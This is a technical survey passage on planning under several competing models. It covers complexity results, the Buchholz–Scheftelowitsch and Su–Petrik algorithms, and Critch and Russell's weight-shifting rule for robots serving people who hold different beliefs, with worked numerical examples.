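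The subset-product problem asks whether some of the whole numbers n₁, …, n_k multiply to exactly a target N. It can be encoded in two models, each with k states in a row, one per number. In each state the agent either skips the number or includes it. Skipping moves the agent to the next state with certainty. Including nᵢ moves it there with probability 1/nᵢ in model 1 and 1/nᵢ² in model 2, and otherwise ends the run with no reward. Reaching the end of the row gives a reward of 2/N in model 1 and −1 in model 2.

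If the included numbers multiply to M, the agent reaches the end with probability 1/M in model 1 and 1/M² in model 2. The two values add up to

2/(MN) − 1/M² = 1/N² − (1/M − 1/N)².

The squared term is zero only when M = N, so some policy reaches a total of 1/N² exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 6, including 2 and 3 gives 1/36, or about 0.0278. The next best choice is 5 alone, which gives about 0.0267. Equal weights halve all these totals, and discounting scales them all by the same factor, since every successful walk has the same length.

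Letting the policy use memory or random choice doesn't help. An agent that is still walking has learned nothing from the states except that it has survived, and a random policy only averages over choices of numbers, so it can't beat the best single choice. The problem is hard because whether to include a number depends on the product of the numbers already included. In an ordinary MDP, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, which makes value iteration fast. Here, the agent's earlier choices determine its belief when it reaches a state, and k numbers can produce up to 2ᵏ different beliefs.

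The known results are stronger with more models and a worst-case objective. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, survey the case where the number of steps is fixed and the policy must reach a given return in every model. For policies with memory, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of storage, however long it takes. For randomised policies that use only the state and the time, they prove that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

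Polynomials appear because a stationary policy's values contain products of its action probabilities, and the best probabilities may be irrational. If the return of 4 in the swapped-action example is reduced to 2, the stationary policy with the best worst-case value takes a₁ with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

Bovy and colleagues also identify a property that keeps some classes of problem from getting harder with several models. In these classes, drawing a model at random gives another problem of the same class. For example, if the agent never observes anything, hiding the model from it as well leaves the problem NP-complete, as it was with a single model. MDPs lack this property when their transitions differ, because a random draw between two fully observed models gives a problem that is only partly observed.

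Even so, the hidden-model problem is easier than a general POMDP, because the hidden part never changes and the agent sees everything else. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) shows that some questions that are undecidable for POMDPs are decidable for this kind of problem, and that some even have efficient solutions. Grand-Clément shows that, with discounting, the agent can optimise up to some step and then follow any stationary policy, and the designer can make the loss as small as they like by moving that cut-off later. In the swapped-action example, everything after the first ten steps is worth at most 4/2¹⁰, or about 0.004. But the number of histories up to the cut-off can still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

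### Turning the averaged model into a guarantee

The exact problem is hard and the averaged model is easy to solve, so it would help to know how wrong the averaged model can be. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, needed such a guarantee for robots that explore without knowing exactly what their actions do. They call a policy δ-safe if a robot recalled at a random moment could still get home with probability at least δ. Their δ is a probability, not a share of the best attainable value. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general.

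They give an example with two equally likely models in which a policy looks safe under the averaged transitions but is not safe under the robot's actual beliefs. Averaging is misleading in the same way when the actions are swapped. An agent that always takes a₂ has probability ½ of ever leaving the starting state, but in the averaged model it is certain to leave eventually.

Moldovan and Abbeel's remedy is to keep the averaged transitions and lower the rewards. First rescale the rewards so that every policy's return lies between 0 and 1 in every model, from every state. Then add to the averaged reward for action a in state s the correction

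σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a))],

where P is the transition probability in a model, already multiplied by the discount factor, P̄ is its average, and E averages over the models by weight. The correction is never positive. It allows for the worst case, in which a next state is worth the full 1 in exactly those models where it is less likely than average. They prove that the value of any policy in this corrected model is at most its true weighted sum.

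In the swapped-action example, returns go up to 4, so the rescaling divides them by 4. If leaving the starting state ends the walk, that state is the only next state to consider. After discounting, a₂ stays there with probability ½ in model 1 and 0 in model 2, so the average is ¼. Model 2's probability is ¼ below the average, and model 2 has half the weight, so σ is −1/8. In the original units that is −½, which lowers the averaged reward of a₂ from 2 to 1.5. The policy "always a₂" takes the action 4/3 times in discounted terms, so its corrected value is 4/3 × 1.5 = 2, which equals the true value.

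The bound is looser for the other policies. It gives "a₂ first, then a₁" a value of 1.5, although the true sum is 2.25. "Always a₂" therefore still has the highest value in the corrected model, but the model no longer overestimates that policy's sum. Moldovan and Abbeel similarly describe their own method as guaranteed safe but potentially suboptimal.

The tightness of the bound also depends on how the designer formulates the problem. If leaving with a₂ gave a reward of 3 immediately and the rest of its return in a further state, the correction would also have to cover the disagreement about reaching that state, and the bound for "always a₂" would drop to 4/3. The correction also applies every time the agent takes a disputed action, so a long run of such actions can push the bound below zero, where it is no longer useful.

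In exchange, Moldovan and Abbeel report, their method takes little more computation than planning in a known MDP. It first solves an ordinary MDP for the best way home, and then a constrained MDP for the best exploration that keeps the bound on returning home above δ. They ran it on grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

When the theorem is applied to a weighted sum, it guarantees only the sum, so a policy can still do badly in one of the models. For example, "always a₂" has a guaranteed score of 2 but earns nothing in model 1.

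## How are weighted-sum policies computed, and how well do they do in each model?

When the models' transitions differ, the best action in one state depends on what the policy does in the others, so a solver can't choose actions one state at a time. Some methods search combinations of actions until they can prove that no better policy exists, which limits them to small problems. Others improve an initial policy step by step and may stop before reaching the best one.

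### Integer programs and local search

*Computation of weighted sums of rewards for concurrent MDPs* presents five algorithms for finding a stationary policy with discounted rewards. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch start from the state-action frequencies μ_k(s, a) in each model k. The same policy must produce the frequencies in every model, so μ_k(s, a) must equal the policy's probability of choosing a in s times the total frequency of s in model k. Both factors are unknown, which makes the problem hard to solve.

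If the policy has to be deterministic, a yes-or-no variable x(s, a) can replace that product. It is 1 for the action that the policy takes in state s and 0 for every other action, and

μ_k(s, a) ≤ x(s, a)/(1 − γ) for every model k.

If x(s, a) is 0, the policy cannot take action a in state s in any model, and if it is 1, the constraint has no effect because no frequency can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly given enough time.

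The solver first allows fractional values of x, which gives an upper bound on the weighted sum, but this bound can be loose. In the swapped-action example with equal weights, suppose x is ½ for both actions. With γ = ½, each frequency can then be as high as 1, which is enough for model 1 to use only a₁ and model 2 only a₂. The bound is ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5, although no stationary policy scores more than 2. To close such gaps, the solver has to fix x at 0 or 1 in one state after another, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states.

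Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch's local search changes the policy in one state at a time. Suppose the agent in the same example always takes a₂. Giving a₁ a probability of x would raise the value in model 1 by 2x/(1 + x) and lower the value in model 2 by 2x/(1 − x/2). With equal weights, the loss exceeds the gain for every positive x, so the search leaves the policy unchanged. The change in value has this fractional form in every model, so with K models the search can find the best change in probability from the roots of a polynomial of degree 2K − 2. A simpler version uses only deterministic policies and swaps one action for another.

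Every accepted change raises the weighted sum, and the search ends when no change in a single state would raise it further. It can therefore miss a better policy that requires changes in two states at once. For the robot with two locked doors, if the model in which key 1 works has a weight of 0.4, using key 1 at both doors scores 0.4 and using key 2 at both scores 0.6. A search that reaches the first policy stops there, because switching to key 2 at only one door jams a lock in each model and scores 0. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch give an example with four models and three states that has four such stopping points, with scores from 3.227 to 3.623.

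They compared the algorithms on 100 randomly generated problems of each size, and limited the integer program to 600 seconds per problem on the larger ones. Exact methods became slow above about 300 states. At the largest size, neither MATLAB's integer solver nor CPLEX, a leading commercial one, found any valid policy within the limit. The local searches still performed acceptably with 1,000 states, and their largest deviation from the optimum was around 0.4%. General-purpose non-linear solvers did worst. One formulation, which treated the policy and the frequencies as separate unknowns, often produced no valid policy.

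When a problem is too large to solve exactly, an upper bound on the weighted sum shows how far a local search's result could fall below the optimum. The simplest bound comes from solving each model separately and adding the weighted results. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch tighten it by limiting how often any policy could visit each state. With three models, 200 states and five actions, the local searches came within 0.3% of the bound on average and 0.4% at worst. With five models, five states and five actions, the average gap was 1.3% and the largest was 3.0%.

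These problems are probably easier than real ones. The random transition matrices spread each action's probability over all the states, so in a large model the actions hardly differ. With 200 states, the expected reward one step ahead typically varies between actions by only 2 or 3%, so even a poorly chosen policy can't lose much. When Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch generated models in which every action leads to one state with certainty, the integer program ran out of time on smaller problems and the non-linear solver more often stopped at a local optimum that wasn't global.

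Randomising the policy made little difference in most of the tests. The best randomised policy beat the best deterministic one by at most 3.7% on small random problems and 0.6% on larger ones. In a hand-made example with three models and two states, the advantage was about 5%.

### Working backwards with fixed weights

Steimle and colleagues study problems with a fixed number of steps, where the policy may depend on the state and the time. Some deterministic policy is then optimal among those allowed, so an integer program can consider only deterministic policies and still find an optimal one. But it needs a binary variable for each action in each state at each step.

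Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, note that such programs had been limited to small instances and present two alternatives, branch-and-cut and policy-based branch-and-bound. They are called decomposition methods because, once the policy is fixed, a solver can evaluate each model separately.

Branch-and-bound fixes part of a policy and calculates an upper limit on how well any completion of it could do. One way to get this limit is to choose the best remaining actions separately for each model. Suppose the agent in the swapped-action example has only two attempts. If it starts with a₁, it earns 1 in model 1 and at most ½ × 4 = 2 in model 2, so the equally weighted sum is at most 1.5. If it starts with a₂, it earns at most ½ in model 1 and 4 in model 2, so the limit is 2.25. The policy "a₂ first,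 then a₁" reaches 2.25, so the solver can discard every policy that starts with a₁ without examining them. *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) develops a search over policies for problems with no fixed end.

Steimle, Kaufman and Denton also have a fast heuristic, Weight-Select-Update. Like value iteration, it works backwards from the last step, but it keeps a separate value for each model. In every state it takes the action with the highest

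Σ_m w_m × Q_m(s, a),

where w_m is the weight of model m and Q_m(s, a) is the immediate reward in model m plus the value of the remaining steps there. It then uses the chosen action to update the values in all the models. Because the values stay separate, an action that always fails in model 1 keeps its value of zero there, however often the agent retries it. Steimle and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error for the case of two models.

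With two attempts and equal weights, the heuristic starts with the second attempt. Action a₁ scores ½ × 1 = 0.5 and a₂ scores ½ × 4 = 2, so it chooses a₂. At the first attempt, a₁ scores 1.5 and a₂ scores 2, so it chooses a₂ again. The resulting policy has a value of 2, although taking a₂ first and then a₁ has a value of 2.25.

The mistake lies in giving the models equal weights at the second attempt, when a failed a₂ has already shown that model 1 holds.

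### Adjusting the weights to the state and time

*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* corrects this by replacing the fixed weights with ones that depend on the state and the time. Let b_t(m, s) be the joint probability that model m is the true one and that the agent is in state s at step t. At the first step it is the weight of the model times the probability of starting in s:

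b₁(m, s) = w_m × Pr(s₁ = s).

The weights for later steps follow from the current policy π and each model's transition probabilities P_m:

b_{t+1}(m, s′) = Σ_s Σ_a P_m(s′ | s, a) × π_t(a | s) × b_t(m, s).

Dividing these weights by their sum over the models would give the probability that an agent would assign to each model if it knew only the state and the time, not its whole history.

After calculating the weights for the current policy, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and sets

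π_t(s) = the action a that maximises Σ_m b_t(m, s) × Q_{t,m}(s, a).

The algorithm calculates Q_{t,m} using the actions it has already chosen for the later steps. It then recalculates the weights for the new policy and repeats both passes until the weighted value stops rising.

Suppose the algorithm starts from the policy that Weight-Select-Update found, which chooses a₂ at both attempts. Under this policy, the agent is always in the starting state at the second attempt in model 1 and never in model 2, so the weights there are ½ and 0. Action a₁ scores ½ × 1 = 0.5 and a₂ scores 0, so the second action changes to a₁. At the first attempt, a₂ scores ½ × ½ + ½ × 4 = 2.25 and a₁ scores 0.5, so the first action stays a₂ and the algorithm has found the best policy in one pass.

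To see why the weighted value never falls, fix the policy at every step except t. The weighted value is then

(expected rewards before step t) + Σ_s Σ_m b_t(m, s) × Q_{t,m}(s, π_t(s)).

Rewards before step t and the weights b_t depend only on earlier actions, and Q_{t,m} depends only on what happens from step t onwards. The choice in each state at step t therefore affects only that state's term in the total. Picking the action that makes this term largest can't lower the total, because the old action is one of the options.

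This formula stays exact throughout the pass because the algorithm works backward. When it reaches step t, the earlier steps still follow the old policy, which it used to calculate the weights, and the later steps already follow the new one. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the value eventually stops rising.

One round of the algorithm takes roughly as much work as running value iteration once in every model. Recomputing all the weights and values after each change would take far longer. In the worst case, the number of rounds can grow exponentially. On one test problem, however, Su and Petrik tried three starting policies, and the results were practically the same from the third round on.

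Like the local search, this method only guarantees that no change in a single state at a single step would improve the policy. It also gets stuck at the two locked doors if it starts from key 1. Weight-Select-Update chooses key 2 at both doors because 0.6 is greater than 0.4. Su and Petrik start from the Weight-Select-Update policy, so their result is never worse than that policy on the models used for planning.

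### Gains over the averaged model

Su and Petrik computed policies from one random sample of models and tested them on another, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The test problems were swimming up a river, controlling a pest population (with a small and a large sample of models), managing an inventory and choosing HIV treatments. The policies covered 15 steps in the HIV problem and 50 in the others. The last column of the table gives the average return of a planner who is told which model is true, an upper limit that a policy without this information may be unable to reach.

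| Problem | States | Models for planning | Averaged model | Weight-Select-Update | Coordinate ascent | True model known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 20 | 100 | 201 | 203 | 204 | 210 |
| Pests, small sample | 51 | 100 | −2,147 | −1,915 | −1,067 | −882 |
| Pests, large sample | 51 | 1,000 | −704 | −542 | −361 | −168 |
| Inventory | 20 | 100 | 323 | 323 | 323 | 332 |
| HIV treatment (thousands) | 4 | 50 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 53 |

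On pest control, coordinate ascent's losses were roughly half those of planning in the averaged model. It gained 1.5% on the river problem and made no visible difference on the other two problems. The evidence for coordinate ascent therefore comes mostly from one kind of problem, and a designer could first plan in the averaged model as a baseline that takes little computation.

Coordinate ascent took about 70 minutes on the largest problem, which has 1,000 models, while solving the averaged model took 28 minutes. With 100 pest models, the times were 5.4 and 0.4 minutes. Su and Petrik say coordinate ascent takes 3 to 10 times as long, but the ratios of the run times they report range from about 2.5 to more than 25. The highest ratio comes from the HIV problem, which both methods solved in under a second.

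Su and Petrik also tested methods that can use memory. Two approximate POMDP solvers failed to finish within 900 minutes on three of the five problems and earned less than coordinate ascent on the other two. A sampling method that learns about the model as it acts did slightly better than coordinate ascent on inventory, earning 327 against 323, but worse on every other problem. They prove that the advantage of memory can grow in proportion to the number of steps, but their benchmarks show that approximate solvers may fail to achieve it.

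### The worst-served model

Su and Petrik report the mean and standard deviation of the returns, but not the return in the worst model. On the smaller pest-control problem, the standard deviation was 1,986 for coordinate ascent, 3,119 for Weight-Select-Update and 3,577 for the averaged model. The smaller spread suggests that coordinate ascent didn't achieve its higher average by doing badly in a few models, but confirming this would require the return in the worst model.

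Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch give the value in every model for one realistic example. A manager runs four servers with room for nine jobs and can switch servers off to save energy, but a server takes time to start again. Jobs may arrive at a low, medium or high rate, which gives three models with 150 states each. The manager wants to minimise a discounted cost that combines the number of jobs in the system with the energy used.

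| Weights on low, medium and high load | Cost at low load | Cost at medium load | Cost at high load | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1,697 | 9,172 | 10,042 | 20,911 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3,410 | 5,967 | 9,694 | 19,070 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 4,245 | 6,344 | 9,247 | 19,836 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 1,945 | 6,756 | 9,297 | 17,998 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1,899 | 6,714 | 9,310 | 17,923 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1,978 | 6,060 | 9,711 | 17,749 |

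The deterministic local search took about 2 seconds and the randomised one about 8, while the integer program reached its 600-second limit. Planning for a single load gives a total cost 7 to 18% higher than planning with equal weights.

The local search did not always find the best policy. For weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it returned a policy with costs of 2,166, 6,146 and 9,484, a weighted cost of about 5,222. The policy it found for weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 has costs of 1,995, 6,047 and 9,711, a weighted cost of 5,159 under the first set of weights. The first policy's weighted cost is therefore at least 1.2% above the optimum, three times the search's largest reported deviation on the random problems.

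A policy can perform poorly in a model that is given no weight. The policy planned only for high load has 2.5 times the minimum cost when the load is low. Moving a weight of 0.2 to low load cuts that cost by more than half and raises the cost at high load by only 0.5%. But the cost at medium load, which still has no weight, rises by 6%.

Equal weights can still lead to unequal relative losses across the models. The equally weighted policy costs 17% more than necessary at low load, 1.6% more at medium load and 5% more at high load. Costs at low load are small in absolute terms, so a large relative loss there adds little to the sum. The best deterministic policy for the same weights has a total cost only 1% higher, but it costs 28% more than necessary at low load.

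With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, medium load becomes the worst-served model, at 12.5% above its minimum, and the total is 1% higher than with equal weights. A manager who saw only the totals would choose equal weights and might never learn that a policy with a slightly higher total treats the worst-served model better.

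## What happens to the weights when evidence favours one person's model?

The server manager could choose one set of weights and keep it, because all the costs were the manager's own. If two people with different beliefs share a machine, fixed weights can leave both worse off.

Critch studies this case, both alone and with Russell. Each person has a model of the machine's surroundings and a utility function, which scores whole sequences of events. The two models must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, but they may differ on everything else, even on which states exist. Each person knows which policy the machine will follow and what the other believes, and they still disagree.

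### Why the best deals maximise a weighted sum

Critch proves that a policy is weakly Pareto optimal, with each person judging by their own beliefs, exactly when it maximises

w₁ × V₁(π) + w₂ × V₂(π)

for some weights that are not negative and sum to one. V₁ is the first person's expected utility under the first person's beliefs, and V₂ is the second person's under theirs.

One direction is immediate, since a policy that was better for both people would have a higher weighted sum.

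Conversely, suppose a policy is weakly Pareto optimal. With finitely many steps, actions and observations, there are finitely many deterministic policies, and the machine can mix them with a coin toss at the start, so the achievable set is a convex polygon. No point in the polygon is both above and to the right of the policy's point, so a straight line through that point separates the polygon from the region that would be better for both. The line can't slope upwards, so the weights in its equation are not negative, and the policy maximises the weighted sum with those weights.

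Critch and Russell require full Pareto optimality, so their version needs positive weights to rule out the ties that a zero weight allows.

### How an observation changes the weights

Suppose the machine has taken actions a and made observations o. The probability that person j gives to this history has two factors: the probability that the policy chooses those actions, and P_j(o | a), the probability of the observations given the actions. Both people know the policy, so the first factor is the same for both. The machine's next choice therefore affects the weighted sum only through

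w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂],

where E_j[U_j] is what person j expects from that point on. The best choice maximises this expression, so person j's weight is now w_j × P_j(o | a). Each new observation multiplies the weight by the probability that the person had given it. The hidden-model problem leads to the same rule through Bayes' theorem.

Only the ratio between the weights matters, so they can be rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a human and another party start with equal weights, and then something happens to which the human gave probability 0.1 and the other party 0.8. The human's share falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 1/9. After three such observations, it is 0.1³/(0.1³ + 0.8³) = 1/513. For the human to still have half the weight by then, the starting weights would have to be 512 to 1 in the human's favour.

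An observation that both people thought equally likely multiplies both weights by the same number, so their relative weights don't change. If the two share all their beliefs, this is true of every observation, and the rule reduces to maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi.

Financial markets can shift influence in a similar way. In the model of *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), when traders differ only in their beliefs about average growth, the one with the most accurate forecast eventually dominates. But a trader who wrongly dismisses an informative signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it far too much.

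### Why both people accept the shift beforehand

In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

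A robot that keeps the same weights after seeing the cake can't carry out the bet. With a weight above 2/3 on Alice it always gives her the whole cake, with a weight below 1/3 it always gives Bob the whole cake, and in between it always splits the cake. Critch and Russell show that choosing how to break ties at 1/3 or 2/3 doesn't help either. When the weights follow the recursion, equal starting weights become 0.9 for whoever guessed the colour correctly and 0.1 for the other, so the robot gives the correct guesser the whole cake. Any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 produces the same bet.

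Each person gives up cake in a case they consider unlikely and gets more in a case they consider likely, without having to admit that the other might be right.

### When the agent holds the true model

When an agent plans with both its own model and a human's, the weight on the human's model tends to shrink because hers is the wrong one. It can shrink so fast that the guarantee she had at the start no longer holds.

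Suppose a robot works for four rounds, and in each round it either mops the floor or inspects its wiring. Mopping is worth 2 in the human's model and 0 in the agent's. Inspecting is worth 0 in the human's model and 1 in the agent's. After each round a sensor reads "dry" or "wet". A dry reading has probability 0.8 in the agent's model and 0.1 in the human's. The two models start with equal weights, and there is no discounting. The robot mops whenever the human's model has more than 1/3 of the total weight.

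| Readings so far | Human's share | Value still to come in the human's model | Best possible value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 7.72 | 8 |
| One dry | 1/9 | 3.42 | 6 |
| Two dry | 1/65 | 0 | 4 |
| Three dry | 1/513 | 0 | 2 |

At the start, the policy's expected value in the human's model is 97% of the best possible. By her own estimate, she loses only 0.28 compared with a robot that always mops, while the expected value in the agent's model rises by 2.34. The policy initially meets a lower bound of 80% in the human's model, but it fails after one dry reading, when its value there falls to 57% of the best possible. After two dry readings, that value is zero. The human gave two dry readings a 1% chance, but their true chance is 64%.

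The initial figure of 7.72 is correct as an average over the human's expectations, but it poorly predicts what will happen, because under the true probabilities the robot's mopping is worth 3.33 to her on average. A bound protects her later on only if the designer requires it to hold from every state.

The argument from mutual acceptance is also weaker here. Alice and Bob choose their bet, but a person who works beside a robot has usually made no such deal. If the designer uses the weighted sum only to make the robot's behaviour match that person's expectations, the person has no reason to agree that it should match them less each time something surprises her.

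### Is agreement based on a false belief worth anything?

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but they can't both be right about the cake. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that this kind of agreement has no moral force. He imagines a poor country that could be joined to a rich neighbour by a bridge. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring so much trade that the old way of life will disappear, and they welcome that. The others love the old way of life and expect too little traffic to threaten it. Everyone wants the bridge, but their reasons conflict, so Mongin concludes that an international organisation shouldn't fund it on the basis of their agreement.

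Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a narrower test. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it and there is at least one belief under which they would all prefer it. The cake bet fails this test because Alice prefers it to an even split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob prefers it only if that probability is below 1/3.

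The test allows some deals between people who disagree. In one of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, an inventor is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but won't risk her own money. An investor thinks the chance is 30% but is willing to put up the money for half the profit. Both would still accept the deal if the investor were also 90% sure, so the test allows it as a way of sharing risk.

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the change under each person's beliefs in turn. *A Welfare Criterion For Models With Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) instead calls an outcome inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the people's beliefs. The cake bet fails this test too. Even if Alice's belief is correct, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. The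 robot could give her 28.5 and still give him 3 by ignoring the colour, giving her the whole cake 85% of the time and splitting it otherwise.

Bets can also destroy value. In Brunnermeier and colleagues' example, two economists bet $100 on whether a pillow has natural or artificial filling. Each is 90% sure of winning. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and they split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $55, although together they are certain to lose $50.

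A defender of the bet can reply that a person's probabilities only help describe that person's preferences, so nobody else has grounds to overrule them, and a bet on the price of oil is no different from a trade of apples for bananas. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent but reject it because people treat beliefs and tastes differently. It makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, but not what one ought to enjoy. The reply is even weaker when the agent's model is assumed to be true, because the designer already takes the human's belief to be mistaken.

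Deciding what should replace the weighted sum is harder. These tests can reject a deal, but Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't rank every pair of outcomes. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier theorems showing that a group whose members have different beliefs can't in general use a single set of probabilities and a single utility function while also respecting every unanimous preference and avoiding a dictator. Critch's rule avoids a dictator by giving up the single set of probabilities. It uses Alice's probabilities to value her cake and Bob's to value his. Critch concedes that tying a person's interests to that person's beliefs in this way looks unnatural, because forecasting well doesn't make someone's interests more important.

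### Reopening the deal

A person who has lost a bet may want to renegotiate. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) simulated a robot on a grid with two goals. Person 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. Person 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move fails with probability 0.2.

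In a world where moves always succeed, the robot first headed for goal 2. Eight successful moves multiplied Person 2's weight relative to Person 1's by 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and the robot then turned towards goal 1. Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each point on the path, using Person 2's model, to estimate what Person 2 would expect to receive. The estimate stayed high until the robot turned, then fell sharply. In a world where moves can fail, the robot's first move failed. Person 1's model gave failure zero probability, so Person 1's weight fell to zero at once and could never recover.

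These two runs illustrate the theorem on one small grid. They show when a losing party would be tempted to leave, but not how real people would react. The theorem partly addresses this problem by showing that, after any history both people considered possible, the policy still maximises the sum with the current weights. Reopening the deal could therefore help the loser only at the winner's expense. If Alice expected Bob to back out whenever the cake was red, she would have no reason to promise him the whole of a green one. Critch and Russell say that the bargain works only if both sides are willing to uphold it after the bets are settled.

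People might still not want the deal. In a review that NIPS published with *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), a referee objected that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto optimal one that favours someone else. Critch agrees that Pareto optimality isn't enough, because a machine that serves one person and ignores the other can satisfy it. A workable deal must also give each person at least what they could get without it.

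### Correcting beliefs first

In the mopping example, the designer could tell the human before the robot starts that dry readings are common. If she accepted this and the starting weights were still equal, the weights would never shift, and the robot would mop in all four rounds. She would get 8 instead of a true average of 3.33, and the value in the agent's model would fall from 2.34 to 0. The side with the better model therefore gains by withholding what it knows. Once the two sides agreed on the facts, they might choose different starting weights, but they would then be bargaining over the robot's work rather than a mistake.

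Critch's theorem allows this, since it applies only to disagreements that survive discussion, which is a demanding condition. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's result that two people who start from the same probabilities must have equal updated probabilities if each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. A disagreement that fits Critch's theorem must therefore come from different starting beliefs, not from private information.

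Mongin also gives an example in which two people reverse their opinions after sharing them. Each privately draws a ball, with replacement, from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Each then says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Only someone who had drawn a white ball would say this, so when they hear each other's answers, both realise that they each drew one and that the total is even. Critch suggests that people could trade such information, with one person accepting a lower weight in return for learning what the other has observed, but he leaves the procedure for future work.

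Such a procedure would also have to deal with dishonesty, because people can gain by misreporting their beliefs. The cake example shows this, contrary to another referee's view that the shifting weights remove the motive to cheat by rewarding a model that predicts well. Suppose the weights start equal and Bob reports his beliefs honestly, but Alice claims that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights favour her by 5 to 1 and she still gets all of it. If it is green, they favour Bob by only 9 to 5, so the robot splits it. Under her true beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, more than the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18, which is less than an even split would give him.

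Even honest people may be unable to state exact probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that a test based on one shared belief may be too narrow for people who don't reason with precise probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) represents each person's beliefs by a set of plausible probabilities and finds that spurious agreement can arise even when everyone has the same set. It describes rules for merging beliefs that keep every combination of the plausible probabilities. Critch's recursion needs one number from each person for every observation, so applying it to such sets would require a further rule for choosing among the probabilities.

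## Why can the best weighted sum be unsafe, or poor in the human's model?

The policy that exactly maximizes the weighted sum can still be unsafe or poor in the human's model. Suppose a robot has three policies, all stationary and deterministic. The designer requires a value of at least 8 in the agent's model, which is 80% of the best value attainable there, and wants as much value as possible in the human's model.

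| Policy | Value in the agent's model | Value in the human's model | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Compromise | 8 | 1 | 1 + 7w |
| Expected | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

The expected policy is the one the human expects to see. The designer wants the compromise, because it meets the bound and has a higher value in the human's model than the efficient policy. But the compromise has a higher weighted sum than the efficient policy only if w is below 1/3, and a higher sum than the expected policy only if w is above 9/17 (about 0.53), so no weight gives the compromise the highest sum.

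Hanni and colleagues describe two failures, and the weight w determines which one occurs. When w is above 1/2, the robot follows the efficient policy, which meets the safety bound in the agent's model but has zero value in the human's model. When w is below 1/2, it follows the expected policy, which is optimal in the human's model but violates the safety bound in the agent's model.

The compromise is Pareto optimal, but like the mixed site in the mining example, it lies below the line that joins its two rivals. The compromise is worth 8 in the agent's model and 1 in the human's, while the point on the line worth 8 in the agent's model is worth 2 in the human's. If the compromise were worth 3 in the human's model, any weight between 0.47 and 0.6 would select it. A designer usually can't tell in advance whether a compromise lies above or below the line, because that requires knowing the values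 of the policies.

In *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, Perny and Weng measured how well weighted-sum policies balance two objectives on 100 random grid worlds. Each action gave two rewards, one between 0 and 0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 1, so the objectives usually conflicted. In most of the worlds, the weighted sum produced a bad compromise. Both rewards belonged to the same MDP, so differing transition probabilities didn't cause the bad compromises.

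Perny and Weng instead minimise the largest weighted shortfall from the best value of each objective (plus a very small multiple of the total shortfall). In the three-policy example, the efficient policy falls short by 0 and 10, the compromise by 2 and 9, and the expected policy by 10 and 0. With equal weights, the compromise is chosen because its largest shortfall is 9, while the other two each have a shortfall of 10. But if the robot may choose at random, it does better on this measure by tossing a fair coin between the other two policies, which gives 5 in each model and breaks the bound of 8. The method can therefore choose an unsafe policy, and the designer would still have to find the right weights.

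### Changing the units

At w = 0.6, the efficient policy scores 6 and the expected policy scores 4, so the robot chooses the efficient policy and meets the bound. If the designer triples every reward in the human's model, the expected policy scores 0.4 × 30 = 12 at the same weight. The robot then chooses the expected policy, which is worth 0 in the agent's model.

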